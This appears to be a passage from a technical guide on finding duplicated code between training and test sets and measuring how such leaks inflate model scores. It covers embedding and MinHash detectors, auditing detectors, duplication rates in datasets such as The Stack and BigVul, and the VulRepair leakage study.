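An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of code. A trained network tends to give similar pieces similar embeddings, so software can search for copies by finding the training samples whose embeddings are closest to that of each test sample. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats embeddings as vectors and equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Because the network does not depend on exact wording, this search can find copies with new names, reordered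 lines or, sometimes, a different algorithm.

The main difficulty is choosing a cosine similarity threshold. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) describes a search for reusable functions with several embedding models, whose best thresholds ranged from 0.528 to 0.915. The threshold that suited BGE-small, 0.706, would have rejected every confirmed match found with StarCoder2 and let through hundreds of false candidates with GraphCodeBERT. A threshold taken from one paper is therefore unreliable with a different model.

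Even a well-chosen similarity threshold only roughly separates copies from other code. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined 128,408 pairs of training samples and test problems, including problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Below a cosine similarity of about 0.35, under 1% of pairs were duplicates in meaning. Above that, the rate rose with similarity, and the paper suggests a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6. But pairs with the same score included both duplicates and non-duplicates, so the paper calls cosine similarity an imperfect proxy.

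Embedding search is also slower than hashing, because every sample must go through a neural network. Many networks limit input length (512 tokens for CodeBERT), so two long functions with the same beginning can look identical. Errors in embedding search also tend to be harder to explain. When two functions have a Jaccard similarity of 0.85, anyone can list the tokens they share, but a high cosine similarity may mean only that both functions parse dates.

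For these reasons, embedding search works best for proposing pairs for people to read, rather than for removing samples automatically. Many of the pairs will be semantic clones, which may be more useful kept as a test of generalisation than deleted.

### Auditing a detector

A detector can report pairs that aren't duplicates (false positives) or miss pairs that are, and these mistakes require different checks. To measure false positives, people read a sample of the reported pairs. Allamanis read 100 random pairs from each of two datasets and judged every one to be a true duplicate. With no errors in 200 pairs, the real rate of false positives is probably below about 1.5%. This check doesn't measure how many duplicates the detector missed, because it includes only pairs the detector found.

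A method that detects near-duplicates accurately in one dataset may not do so in another. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) used MinHash, with two-token shingles and a threshold of 0.7, to compare 83 sets of test problems with StarCoder's pretraining data. People then read all of the roughly 6,700 flagged pairs and found that fewer than 30% were duplicates. All 84 flagged pairs were duplicates for QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs with bugs. Only 221 of 2,175 were duplicates for SWE-Bench, which consists of real bug reports and fixes, and only 8 of 205 for ConDefects, a repair dataset. Removing every flagged sample without reading the pairs would have deleted many valid test problems.

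Their procedure is a good model for other audits. Two people independently placed each pair in one of four groups: unrelated, related but not duplicates, equivalent in meaning, or identical apart from formatting and comments. A third person settled disagreements. Agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (kappa allows for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). Allamanis's labels came from one person, so they can't be checked this way.

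Auditors can better estimate how many samples the detector would wrongly remove by drawing test samples at random and reading one match for each than by drawing random pairs. A cluster of 50 copies contains 1,225 pairs, while a cluster of two contains one, so a random sample of pairs will come mostly from a few large clusters. Those clusters may consist of generated files that are easy to recognise.

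Finding missed copies takes more effort, because almost any two functions picked at random are unrelated. Three checks are practical for a small team:

1. **Plant copies.** Take 200 training functions and edit each in a known way, for example by changing the spacing, renaming one variable, renaming all variables or adding a line. Run the detector on these and record the share it finds for each kind of edit. This shows which edits hide a copy, though not how common those edits are in the dataset.

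2. **Read the nearest neighbours.** Draw 100 test samples that the detector cleared. For each one, use a looser method, such as embedding search, to find the five most similar training samples, and read them. If four of the 100 turn out to have a copy, about 4% of the cleared samples probably do. If none does, the rate is probably below 3%, except for copies that the looser method missed too.

3. **Run a second detector with different weaknesses.** A search that ignores names is a good partner for one that depends on them. Read a sample of the pairs that only one of the two reports.

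Such checks are still needed despite recent comparisons of detectors. Pennino and colleagues measured what MinHash misses among definitions with the same structure, and Zhou and colleagues measured how many of its matches are wrong. Neither study compared exact matching, token fingerprints, MinHash and embeddings on a single set of human-labelled pairs. Renzullo and colleagues cite evidence that specialised source-code comparison tools do better than general measures of text similarity, although some string-matching methods do better on code with heavy structural changes. The best detector therefore depends on how people have altered the copies in the dataset.

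### Running the search at several thresholds

Any single threshold is partly arbitrary. Allamanis found that the results of the token-fingerprint method changed little with the exact thresholds, which is plausible for whole files copied with few edits. Chopra found that the threshold mattered much more for successive versions of files. With MinHash, the text that survived deduplication was twice the size of a typical repository's current code at a threshold of 0.7, 3.3 times at 0.85, and 4.4 times at 0.9.

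The choice of software can matter as much as the threshold. Chopra obtained those figures with BigCode's published script, which left 2.0 times the current code. Chopra's own implementation of the same method left 3.1 times the current code. Evaluators should name the software and its version, along with the unit, the normalisation, the shingle length and the threshold.

The easiest way to cover several thresholds is to store each test sample's highest similarity to any training sample. Evaluators can then count the duplicates at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 without repeating the search. If they use LSH, they have to set it to retrieve pairs at the lowest of these thresholds, or they will undercount the duplicates at that threshold.

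If 12% of the test samples have a match at a similarity threshold of 0.9 and 13% at 0.7, most copies are close to identical and the choice of threshold hardly matters. If the share rises from 12% to 30%, evaluators should read pairs that score between 0.7 and 0.9. These may be edited copies, in which case the lower threshold is right, or separate functions built around the same library calls. Evaluators should choose the threshold before they see how the model scores on those samples, so that they can't pick the one that makes the model look best.

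## How much of a code dataset is duplicated

After a detector sorts a dataset into groups of copies, evaluators usually report the amount of duplication as one of three percentages. These can differ by tens of points for the same dataset, and even careful researchers confuse them.

### Three percentages for one dataset

For the duplication factor, *d*, the share of samples that deduplication removes, Allamanis gives this formula:

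*d* = (|*D*| − |*X*|) / |*D*|

Here |*D*| is the number of samples and |*X*| is the number of groups, where a sample without copies counts as a group of one. If a dataset of 10 samples contains one function four times, another three times, and three others once each, it has five groups, so *d* is (10 − 5)/10, or 50%.

The share of samples with a copy is higher than *d*, at 70%, because seven of the 10 functions have at least one copy elsewhere in the dataset. *d* is lower because it doesn't count the one sample per group that evaluators keep. The difference is the number of groups with two or more members divided by the number of samples, here 2/10.

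Neither percentage takes account of the split into training and test sets. For that, evaluators need the cross-set share, which is the share of test samples that have a copy in the training set. Suppose a random split sends 60% of the samples to training and 40% to the test. For a sample in a group of size *c*, the chance that at least one of its *c* − 1 copies is in the training set is:

1 − 0.4^(*c*−1)

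This gives 93.6% for the function that occurs four times, 84% for the one that occurs three times, and zero for the others. The expected cross-set share is (4 × 93.6% + 3 × 84%)/10, or about 63%.

Datasets with the same *d* can differ in the other two percentages, as these three sets of 10 functions show:

| Group sizes | *d* | Samples with a copy | Cross-set share, 60:40 split | Cross-set share, 90:10 split |
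|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 50% | 100% | 60% | 90% |
| 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 70% | 63% | 70% |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 60% | 59% | 60% |

For the same *d*, many small groups of duplicates contaminate a test set more than one large group does, at least when most of the data goes to training. As the training set grows, the cross-set share approaches the share of samples that have a copy anywhere in the dataset.

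If a dataset contains duplicates and a random split puts more than half of the samples in training, the expected cross-set share is higher than *d*. A pair of copies adds one sample to the count used to calculate *d*, but under a 60:40 split it adds an average of 2 × 0.6, or 1.2, to the number of samples with a copy in training. Allamanis writes that the cross-set share is smaller than *d* once the data is split, but it is larger for all ten datasets in his table. He also describes *d* as the proportion of samples that are duplicated, which would be 70% in the example above, but his formula gives 50%.

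The cross-set share also depends on whether evaluators first remove duplicates within the test set. In a large dataset with the same mix of groups as the 10 functions, removing them would lower the share from 63% to about 55%, because copied functions would no longer count several times.

The duplication factor is still useful for showing how much repeated samples weigh in an average. Allamanis splits any average score into two parts:

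score = (1 − *d*) × (score with one sample per group) + *d* × (score on the extra copies)

Suppose a model handles both of the copied functions correctly but only one of the other three. It gets three of the five distinct functions right, or 60%, and all five of the extra copies. Its score on the 10 functions is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 100%, or 80%. *d* is measured on the set used for scoring, so for a test set it covers only in-test duplicates. The number of answers a model could recall from training depends on the cross-set share.

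### Copies across GitHub

The 70% figure for GitHub mentioned earlier comes from the abstract, as reprinted by Máj, of a paper by Lopes and colleagues that covers 4.5 million projects. But according to the same abstract, 85 million of the 428 million files are distinct, which means 80% are duplicates (1 − 85/428). The paper's combined counts for its four languages also give 80%.

Lopes and colleagues hashed each file, then hashed the counts of its tokens (which ignores order, spacing and comments), and finally used SourcererCC to find files whose tokens were at least 80% similar. Their counts give these duplication factors:

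| Language | Files | *d* by file hash | *d* by token hash | *d* at 80% similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 73 million | 40% | 44% | 57–70% |
| C and C++ | 62 million | 73% | 77% | 82–87% |
| Python | 32 million | 71% | 73% | 77–81% |
| JavaScript | 262 million | 94% | 95% | 96–97% |

The last column has ranges because the published counts include how many files had a similar partner but not how many groups those files formed. In Java, 40.8 million files had distinct token hashes, of which 18.7 million had a similar partner and 22.1 million had none. If the 18.7 million files were all in pairs, *d* would be 57%. If they formed a few very large groups, it would be close to 70%.

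A small minority of projects can account for much of the duplication. Almost 70% of the JavaScript files were libraries that npm, Node's package manager, had downloaded into a folder inside the project. Developers are supposed to leave that folder out of the repository, and only 6% of projects included it. Even without those files, the duplication rate for JavaScript was 89%.

Leaving out all files with fewer than 50 tokens changed *d* by at most about two points, even though the empty file was the most common file in every language, with about 2.2 million occurrences in Python alone.

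Many dataset makers collect code from popular projects in the hope of better quality, which reduces duplication more in some languages than in others. Among the 10,000 projects with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), the rate of identical files was 9% for Java, 28% for Python, 41% for C and C++, and 44% for JavaScript. Among the projects with the most recorded changes, it was 6% for Java but 66% for JavaScript.

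In *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) found an even higher share of exact copies when they built a dataset for pretraining. They took every repository name in several years of GitHub's public event records and downloaded 137 million repositories. These contained 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were distinct, so *d* was about 90%. Forks, which Lopes and colleagues left out, probably account for part of the difference.

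They then selected the files with permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions, and searched them for near-duplicates using MinHash with a threshold of 0.85. This removed another 38.6% of the files, or 53.7% of the data measured in bytes.

The size of a deduplicated dataset doesn't show how much duplication there was. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 784 million files in 32 popular languages in the deduplicated version of The Stack v2. Calculating *d* would also require the number of files before deduplication.

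### Duplicates in datasets for training

Dataset makers usually clean their data before release, so a finished dataset tends to have a lower duplication rate than GitHub as a whole. The makers of all ten datasets that Allamanis examined had taken steps to remove identical files, but *d* was still above 20% in six of them. The two Java datasets mentioned earlier had the lowest and highest rates, with Java-Small at 4.7% and Concode at 68.7%. Most of the remaining duplicates were files or functions with small differences, which exact matching had missed.

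The median group of duplicates contained two samples in nine of the datasets and three in Concode, where a few large groups raised the average to 6.1. About 82% of Concode's functions had at least one copy, a share calculated from the number of groups that Allamanis reports.

This calculation fails for two of the datasets. Allamanis lists 682,700 duplicate groups among the 1.85 million files of the Java GitHub Corpus. Each group contains at least one extra copy, so *d* must be at least 37%, but he gives 24.8%. The first version of the Python docstrings dataset has the same problem. The group counts are probably misprinted, because the cross-set shares in both rows fit the stated values of *d*.

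Allamanis suggests two reasons for the differences between datasets. Small collections from a few carefully chosen projects, such as Java-Small, have fewer duplicates. Datasets of single functions may have more, and he expects that the rates for the others might rise if their files were split into functions. A study of 23,000 Java projects by Golubev and Bryksin, cited by Hernández López and colleagues, gives this some support, since it found that copied methods (Java's functions) were more common than copied files. But the difference between files and functions can't explain everything, because both versions of the Python docstrings dataset consist of functions, and their values of *d* are 9.2% and 31.5%.

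The duplication rate for files may also be a poor guide to the rate for the samples a model has to answer. C#-19, a collection of C# code, has a *d* of 10.6% for files. In one task built on it, a model predicts which variable belongs at a given place in the code, so each such place is a sample. Only 0.5% of these samples were duplicates, about a twentieth of the file rate, because most of the duplicated files were partly generated and contained very few suitable places. Allamanis left the task out of his experiments because so few of its samples were duplicates.

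### Splitting by project

Evaluators can reduce the cross-set share without removing any samples by keeping all of a project's files on the same side of the split. In Java-Large, a random 60:40 split of the files gives an expected cross-set share of 24.1%. Allamanis measured 8.9%, nearly two thirds lower, with the project split that the dataset's makers provide. The comparison is not exact, since the makers' split may not be 60:40.

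Splitting a dataset by project reduces overlap between training and test data because so many copies lie within one project. Hernández López and colleagues cite a study of 8,000 GitHub projects in which most copied code came from the same project, followed by projects in the same field and then projects in other fields. In C#-19, most of the duplicates Allamanis found were within a project because he had already removed duplicates between projects when he built the dataset. A project split should prevent nearly all of that overlap.

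Developers sometimes copy whole libraries or projects. Lopes and colleagues found that 48% of JavaScript projects had at least half of their files in some other project, and 15% had all of them there. The figures for Java were 14% and 6%. The study excluded forks, so any forks in a dataset would add to the duplication.

The overlap between two projects also depends on which project it is measured from. In an example from Lopes and colleagues, project A has four files, three of which also occur in project B. Project B has 20 files, four of which occur in A, because B contains one of the shared files twice. If A is in the test set and B is in the training set, 75% of the test files have a copy in training, but if the projects are swapped, only 20% do. Small projects made up mostly of borrowed code are therefore the most troublesome in a test set.

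Evaluators can treat projects that share a lot of code as a single project when they split the data into training and test sets. They should still search for duplicates between the two sets afterwards, because even a few shared libraries can leave copies of the same code in both.

### Exact copies in vulnerability datasets

Ding and colleagues measured duplication between the training and test sets of four vulnerability detection datasets. They compared the vulnerable functions in each test set with every training sample, ignoring differences in formatting. The share with an identical copy in training was 18.9% for CVEFixes, 12.7% for BigVul, 3.3% for DiverseVul and 0.6% for the Devign data in CodeXGLUE.

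These percentages cover only vulnerable functions. Ding and colleagues write in their introduction that up to 18.9% of test samples had leaked from the training set, but they did not check the harmless functions, which are the majority in many such datasets. The rate for the whole test set could be higher or lower.

The percentages also leave out near-duplicates, so Devign's 0.6% shows only that few of its functions are identical. Some of BigVul's exact copies have contradictory labels, so not every exact copy helps a model.

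The duplicates had different causes. In Devign, two commits (recorded changes to a project) fixed the same vulnerability, so the dataset's makers collected the vulnerable function twice, and one copy went to each side of the split. A search for copied projects would not have found this duplicate.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

A dash in the table means the source gives neither the percentage nor the counts needed to calculate it reliably. For Allamanis's datasets, the share of samples with a copy comes from his group counts, and the cross-set share is what he expects from a random 60:40 split.

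| Dataset | Unit | Detector | *d* | Samples with a copy | Cross-set share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C#-19 | File | Token fingerprints | 10.6% | 14% | 11.7% | Allamanis |
| Java GitHub Corpus | File | Token fingerprints | 24.8% | – | 29.6% | Allamanis |
| Java-Small | File | Token fingerprints | 4.7% | 8% | 5.7% | Allamanis |
| Java-Large | File | Token fingerprints | 20.2% | 31% | 24.1% (8.9% by project) | Allamanis |
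| JavaScript-150k | File | Token fingerprints | 20.7% | 28% | 24.1% | Allamanis |
| Python-150k | File | Token fingerprints | 6.6% | 11% | 8.0% | Allamanis |
| Concode (Java) | Function | Token fingerprints | 68.7% | 82% | 77.8% | Allamanis |
| Python docstrings v1 | Function | Token fingerprints | 9.2% | – | 11.2% | Allamanis |
| Python docstrings v2 | Function | Token fingerprints | 31.5% | 44% | 37.4% | Allamanis |
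| Python Autocomplete | Function | Token fingerprints | 20.3% | 33% | 24.5% | Allamanis |
| GitHub, four languages | File | File hash | 80% | – | – | Máj |
| The Stack, all files | File | File hash | 90% | – | – | Kocetkov and colleagues |
| The Stack, permissive licences | File | MinHash, after exact matching | 38.6% | – | – | Kocetkov and colleagues |
| BigVul | Function | Exact match, formatting ignored | – | – | 12.7% of vulnerable functions | Ding and colleagues |
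| CVEFixes | Function | Exact match, formatting ignored | – | – | 18.9% of vulnerable functions | Ding and colleagues |
| Devign, in CodeXGLUE | Function | Exact match, formatting ignored | – | – | 0.6% of vulnerable functions | Ding and colleagues |
| DiverseVul | Function | Exact match, formatting ignored | – | – | 3.3% of vulnerable functions | Ding and colleagues |
| VulRepair | Function | Exact match, tags ignored | – | – | 58% of distinct test samples | Yadav and Wilson |

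The percentages for Java-Large (24.1%) and CVEFixes (18.9%) don't show which dataset has the worse leak, because the first includes near-duplicate files and the second covers only identical functions. A search for near-duplicates in CVEFixes would find at least as many copies as the exact search did, and possibly far more. The detector alone can change the result greatly. For the same 73 million Java files on GitHub, *d* is 40% by file hash and at least 57% at 80% similarity.

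Cleaning a dataset before measuring duplication can even reverse which of two languages appears more duplicated. Lopes and colleagues started with uncleaned projects and found far more duplication in JavaScript than in Java. Kocetkov and colleagues removed exact copies first, then searched for near-duplicates and removed 36% of the JavaScript files and 39% of the Java files. Most of the extra copying in JavaScript is of identical files, which exact matching had already removed.

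The duplication rate also depends on which projects are sampled, so one dataset's rate is not the rate for Java in general. Lopes and colleagues found that 40% of their Java files were duplicates by file hash, while an earlier study they cite found only 5.2% among nearly 2 million Java files. The earlier study covered 13,000 projects from before GitHub became dominant, and it left out copies that developers had kept within a project as older versions.

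Duplication rates are safest to compare when the same people searched the datasets in the same way. Allamanis searched all six file-level datasets the same way, so it is fair to say that JavaScript-150k has about three times the duplication factor of Python-150k. The four vulnerability datasets that Ding and colleagues checked are slightly less comparable, because two had published splits and the other two were split at random.

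None of these counts covers instruction-tuning datasets, which pair written requests with code and are now commonly used to fine-tune general-purpose models. Many of their samples come from other models rather than from repositories, so duplication rates for GitHub files are a poor estimate of the rates in these datasets.

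## Removing copies and comparing the scores

Evaluators who know which test samples have a copy in the training set can work out how much those copies raised the score by comparing the score with the copies to the score without them. Any other difference in how the two scores were produced can distort the result.

### How copies change an average

In the formula given earlier for splitting an average score, Allamanis calls the score with one sample per group the unbiased score and the score on the extra copies the duplication bias. Their weights are 1 − *d* and *d*. If *c* is the number of times that sample *x* occurs in the dataset *D*, *X* is the set of distinct samples and *f*(*x*) is the model's mark on *x*, then:

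duplication bias = (1/(|*D*| − |*X*|)) Σ (*c* − 1) *f*(*x*)

The sum runs over the distinct samples. A function that occurs four times has a weight of three in the duplication bias, and a function that occurs once has a weight of zero. Subtracting the unbiased score from the observed score gives the distortion:

observed score − unbiased score = *d* × (duplication bias − unbiased score)

Copies within a test set therefore change the score only if the model does better or worse on the extra copies than on the distinct samples as a whole. They can lower the score as well as raise it. In the earlier set of 10 functions, one function occurs four times, another three times and three others once, so *d* is 50%. If a model gets one of the three uncopied functions right and nothing else, its unbiased score is 20% but its observed score is 10%.

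Removing in-test duplicates doesn't solve the problem of recalled answers, because the unbiased score still includes every distinct test sample with a copy in training. Call a test sample leaked if it is a cross-set duplicate and clean if it isn't, and let *q* be the share of distinct test samples that are leaked. As with DIRE, the score is a weighted average of the results on the two kinds of sample, so:

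inflation = score − clean score = *q* × (leaked score − clean score)

Suppose 20% of the test samples are leaked, and the model gets 70% of these right but only 30% of the clean ones. Its full score is 38%, which is 8 points higher than its clean score. Those 8 points are 21% of the full score or 27% of the clean score, so a percentage is unclear unless the evaluators say which score it is relative to. Allamanis describes his largest effect both as a score inflated by up to 100%, which is relative to the clean score, and as performance up to 50% worse, which is the same difference relative to the full score.

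### What each comparison holds fixed

There are three main ways to compare scores with and without leaked samples:

| Comparison | Held fixed | What changes | What could pass for inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score one trained model with and without the leaked test samples | The model and its training data | The test samples | Leaked samples that are easier or harder than clean ones |
| Remove the copies from training, then retrain | The test set | The training data | The loss of useful training samples |
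| Add test samples to the training data, then retrain | The test set and the original training data | The number of leaked samples | The benefit of a larger training set |

Allamanis considers comparing two scores from a single trained model the technically correct method. He trains the model on data that still contains duplicates, then scores it on the test set with and without cross-set duplicates. He removes in-test duplicates from both versions because their effect is arbitrary. If he retrained the model on deduplicated data instead, its score could fall because it had not seen the test answers or because it had fewer useful examples to learn from, and he argues that no method can separate these two causes.

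Allamanis's own results show that retraining without duplicates can change the score. On test data without duplicates, code2vec, a model that names functions, had an F1 of 44.7% when its training data contained duplicates and 46.0% when it didn't. JsNice's F1 fell from 34.4% to 29.4%. Allamanis suggests that the smaller training set may have hurt JsNice at its default settings. Anyone who relied on retraining for the comparison would have counted those five points as inflation.

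The single-model comparison also has a weakness. Leaked samples may be easier than clean ones for reasons unrelated to memorisation, since widely copied code is often simple. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, corrected for this when classifying malicious programs drawn as greyscale images. They calculated what the accuracy on clean images would have been with the same mix of malware families as the leaked images. After this correction, the classifier was still 21 points less accurate on clean images than on leaked ones in the MalNet-Tiny dataset.

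Evaluators of code models could do the same with function length, project or type of bug. This removes only the differences they measure, but it needs no retraining.

### The VulRepair study

VulRepair is a version of CodeT5 fine-tuned to repair vulnerable C and C++ functions. It takes a function with a tag for the type of weakness and markers around the vulnerable lines, and outputs the corrected code. Its developers reported in 2022 that 44% of its repairs matched the reference exactly. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body that reviews research software and data, had given the dataset a badge for reusable material.

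Yadav and Wilson became suspicious when they read the individual repairs. Some required information from the corrected code, which the model shouldn't have had. The dataset, which merges BigVul and CVEFixes, has 6,776 training samples and 1,706 test samples. Removing duplicates within each set leaves 5,183 training samples and 1,615 test samples, including the 796 cross-set duplicates mentioned earlier.

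The researchers fine-tuned VulRepair, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder six times each on each version of the data, changing only the random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training), and averaged the results. On the original data, CodeBERT's exact match score ranged from 23.3% to 39.9%. VulRepair's ranged from 35.1% to 43.5%, so its published score of 44% was slightly above the best of the six runs.

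Yadav and Wilson removed the 796 cross-set duplicates from the training set in one experiment and from the test set in another. They then repeated both experiments with their stricter search, which ignored the weakness tags.

| Data | Training samples | Test samples | VulRepair | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,776 | 1,706 | 40.42% | 33.20% | 38.51% | 40.96% |
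| Copies removed from training | 4,387 | 1,615 | 8.91% | 5.58% | 5.31% | 4.82% |
| Copies removed from the test | 5,183 | 819 | 13.17% | 8.83% | 9.22% | 9.10% |
| Removed from training, tags ignored | 3,995 | 1,595 | 7.14% | 3.59% | 3.75% | 4.11% |
| Removed from the test, tags ignored | 4,918 | 672 | 10.27% | 5.38% | 6.25% | 6.18% |

Removing the copies from training lowered VulRepair's score by 31.5 points, or 78% of the replicated score. Removing them from the test instead lowered it by 27.3 points, or 67%. UniXcoder was marginally the best model on the original data but the worst with the copies removed from training. After that removal, VulRepair's worst seed scored 6.6%, higher than the best seed of each of the other three models.

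*Multi-LLM Collaboration + Data-Centric Innovation = 2x Better Vulnerability Repair* (2024), which describes the repair model VulMaster, reports a similar result from an independent experiment. Retraining VulRepair with the original software and data gave a score within 0.2 points of the published one. When the copies were removed from the training and validation sets and the model was retrained, exact match fell from 44.2% to 10.2%.

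VulMaster scored 20.0% on the cleaned data, about twice VulRepair's score on the same data. A comparison with VulRepair's published score of 44% would have made VulMaster look less than half as good as VulRepair.

#### Why the two deduplicated scores differ

VulRepair scored 8.91% with the copies removed from the training set and 13.17% with the copies removed from the test set. Yadav and Wilson attribute this gap to the size of the training set, which was 4,387 samples in the first case and 5,183 in the second. Their explanation is plausible because another of their experiments shows that these models benefit from more data. When they trained CodeBERT on roughly 530,000 general bug fixes first, its score in the strictest version of the test rose from 5.38% to 24.55%.

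But the two experiments also used different test sets. Removing the copies from training left all 1,615 distinct samples in the test set, including the 796 that had leaked, while removing them from the test set left only the other 819. If the 796 are harder to repair, the average over all 1,615 will be lower even if the two models are equally good.

The published numbers allow a rough check of both explanations. VulRepair's score of 8.91% on 1,615 samples means about 144 correct repairs. If training size made no difference, it would have repaired 13.17% of the 819 clean samples, or about 108, and only 36 of the other 796, or 4.5%. Those 796 would then have to be far harder than the clean samples. If instead the two groups are equally hard, losing 15% of the training samples lowered VulRepair's score by a third and UniXcoder's by nearly half. That is a steep loss, so the gap probably has both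 causes.

Scoring both models on the same 819 samples would show how much the training set contributed. This would require only the saved answers and no further training.

#### How well the model did on the leaked samples

The averages also give an estimate of VulRepair's score on the leaked samples alone. The leaked share is 796/1,615, or 49%. Taking 13.17% as the clean score:

40.42% = 0.51 × 13.17% + 0.49 × leaked score

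The leaked score comes out at about 68%. The same calculation gives 58% for CodeBERT, 69% for GraphCodeBERT and 74% for UniXcoder.

This estimate assumes that a model trained on all 6,776 original samples would do as well on the clean samples as the model trained on the 5,183 distinct ones, and that the 91 duplicates within the original test set didn't shift the average. The estimate isn't very sensitive to the clean score. If the clean score were 8.91%, the leaked score would be 73%.

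So VulRepair probably repaired leaked samples about five times as often as clean ones, yet it still failed on roughly a third of the leaked ones after up to 75 epochs of training. Length may partly explain these failures, because the models took at most 512 tokens of a function as input and generated at most 256, so they could never exactly match a longer reference.

The stricter search removed another 147 of the 819 samples that had passed as clean, mostly because the same code occurred in training under a different weakness tag. The number of correct repairs fell by about 39, from 13.17% of 819 to 10.27% of 672. If the model did equally well on the remaining 672 in both experiments, it had repaired about 26% of the removed samples, compared with 10.27% of the rest. This supports Yadav and Wilson's view that a copy leaks the answer even when its tag is wrong.

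Even the 10.27% is an uncertain measure of repair skill. Yadav and Wilson read 68 of the 819 samples, from eight of the ten most dangerous weakness types. Only 21 had both an accurate label and enough code to show the flaw and its repair. Deduplication doesn't correct wrong labels or incomplete reference repairs.

### Leaking test samples on purpose

The leaked samples in the VulRepair data were functions that two collections happened to share. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) created the leak themselves, so they controlled its size and contents. They split each of three vulnerability detection datasets (Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul) into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data, and fine-tuned CodeT5+, a successor of CodeT5, to get a baseline. They then fine-tuned five more models per dataset, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test set to the training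 data.

Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11 (8 to 11 points out of 100), and F1 kept rising almost linearly as the leak grew. The inflation formula gives a straight line if the gap between the leaked and clean scores stays constant, because inflation is then proportional to *q*. The formula holds only approximately here because F1 isn't a simple average over samples. Dividing the gain by the leaked share suggests a gap of 40 to 55 points. The estimated gap for VulRepair was about 55 points, though on a different task and with a different metric.

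This design keeps the test set and the original training data the same throughout, so neither easier test samples nor lost training data can explain the change in score. The training set does grow, by about 7% when 20% of the test set is added and by a third when all of it is added. Adding 7% more ordinary data is unlikely to have raised F1 by 8 points, but Evertz and colleagues could have checked this by adding the same number of fresh samples to another model's training set. They could also have scored each model separately on the test samples they hadn't leaked, which would have shown any general benefit from the added data.

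The experiment shows that leaked samples inflate scores, but its numbers don't apply directly to real datasets because the leaked samples were exact copies of test samples with the same labels. Real copies often have small edits, and some in BigVul have the opposite label. Evertz and colleagues present their results as illustrations of the mechanism, not as general effect sizes.

### Controlling for the size of the training set

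Removing copies from the training set makes it smaller, so evaluators who retrain need to control for size. The two audits with the most careful controls are both from 2026, and neither concerns code models. One is the malware-image study by Larson and Leach. The other, *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), examines models trained on human ratings to judge how well a caption describes an image. Both designs would work for code models, but the audits' results don't indicate how large the effect would be there.

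#### Same size, with and without copies

For their first control, Larson and Leach deduplicated a dataset and split it into training and test sets. They then drew a random training set, the same size as the deduplicated one, from all images outside the test set. This did not isolate the effect of size, because the random set contained fewer distinct images and could include copies of test images.

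Their better design began with a fixed, deduplicated test set. They removed any image with a near-duplicate in the test set from the pool of remaining images. They then drew training sets of equal size from this pool, some with one image per group of duplicates and some with random images and their copies. They did this at four sizes and also trained on the whole pool.

Models trained on sets with copies were never significantly more accurate than models trained on the same number of distinct images. At full size, they were 4.7 points less accurate on the MaleVis dataset and about 2 points less on two others. Training on the whole pool, with up to 2.3 times as many images but no additional groups, changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The extra copies had almost no value as training data, so Larson and Leach could attribute the drop after deduplication to the test images that no longer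 had a copy in the training set.

That conclusion wouldn't clear up the VulRepair result. Yadav and Wilson had already removed duplicates within the training set, so the 796 samples they removed next made up 15% of the distinct training samples. A suitable control would remove 796 other distinct samples and keep the copies of test samples.

#### Removing similar data but leaving the copies

Zhang and colleagues ran a control of this kind. About 68% of the samples in a test set called Polaris also occurred in Spica, the training set of a captioning metric called Pearl, with the same human ratings. They trained Pearl on four versions of Spica, with three seeds each:

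- the original training set
- a version without the duplicated samples
- a version without the same number of random samples
- a version without the same number of samples that resembled the duplicates but had no copy in any test set

They measured success with Kendall's τ, which compares how Pearl and people rank the captions. They multiplied it by 100, so perfect agreement is close to 100. Pearl scored 61.3 with the original training set and 57.6 without the duplicates.

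To find out how much of that difference came from memorisation, they compared the change on the duplicated test samples with the change on samples whose image wasn't in training at all. This is known as a difference-in-differences:

inflation = (gain on duplicated samples) − (gain on unseen samples)

The original training set gave Pearl 6.4 more points on duplicated samples and 1.2 more on unseen ones. The 1.2 points were the general benefit of having more data, so about 5.2 points of the gain on duplicated samples were specific to the duplicates. When Zhang and colleagues removed similar samples but left the duplicates in, Pearl kept its full advantage on the duplicated samples and lost its advantage on the unseen ones.

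For DENEB, another captioning metric, the method found a specific gain of only 0.3 points, which could have been zero, even though half of the Polaris test samples were in its training set. One reason may be that DENEB's training set stored each duplicated pair of image and caption once, while Pearl's stored each about six times. A high cross-set share therefore shows that a score could be inflated, but evaluators still have to measure whether it is.

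Zhang and colleagues also scored Pearl after every epoch, with and without the duplicates in training. The gap on duplicated samples widened from 2.5 to 10.4 points, while scores on all the other samples stayed within half a point. A gap that grows with each pass over the copies is strong evidence of memorisation. This check would suit code models too, and it may need little extra computation because fine-tuning software often saves the model after every epoch.

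The other check, cross-fitting, keeps the models' training sets the same size. The evaluators divide the training images into five parts and train five models, each without one part. Each image is therefore left out of one model's training data and included in that of the other four. The difference between the first model's score on the image and the average score of the other four measures the effect of training on it. For code, it would make sense to keep all copies of a function, or whole projects, in the same part.

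### Weighting copies instead of deleting them

Deletion throws away small variations that can help a model become more robust. Allamanis suggests an alternative for both training and testing, which is to keep every copy and divide its weight by the size of its group:

unbiased score = (1/|*X*|) Σ *f*(*x*)/*c*

This sum includes every sample in the dataset, even copies. If a function occurs four times, each copy has a weight of 1/4, so together they count as much as a function that occurs once. The loss function uses the same weights during training.

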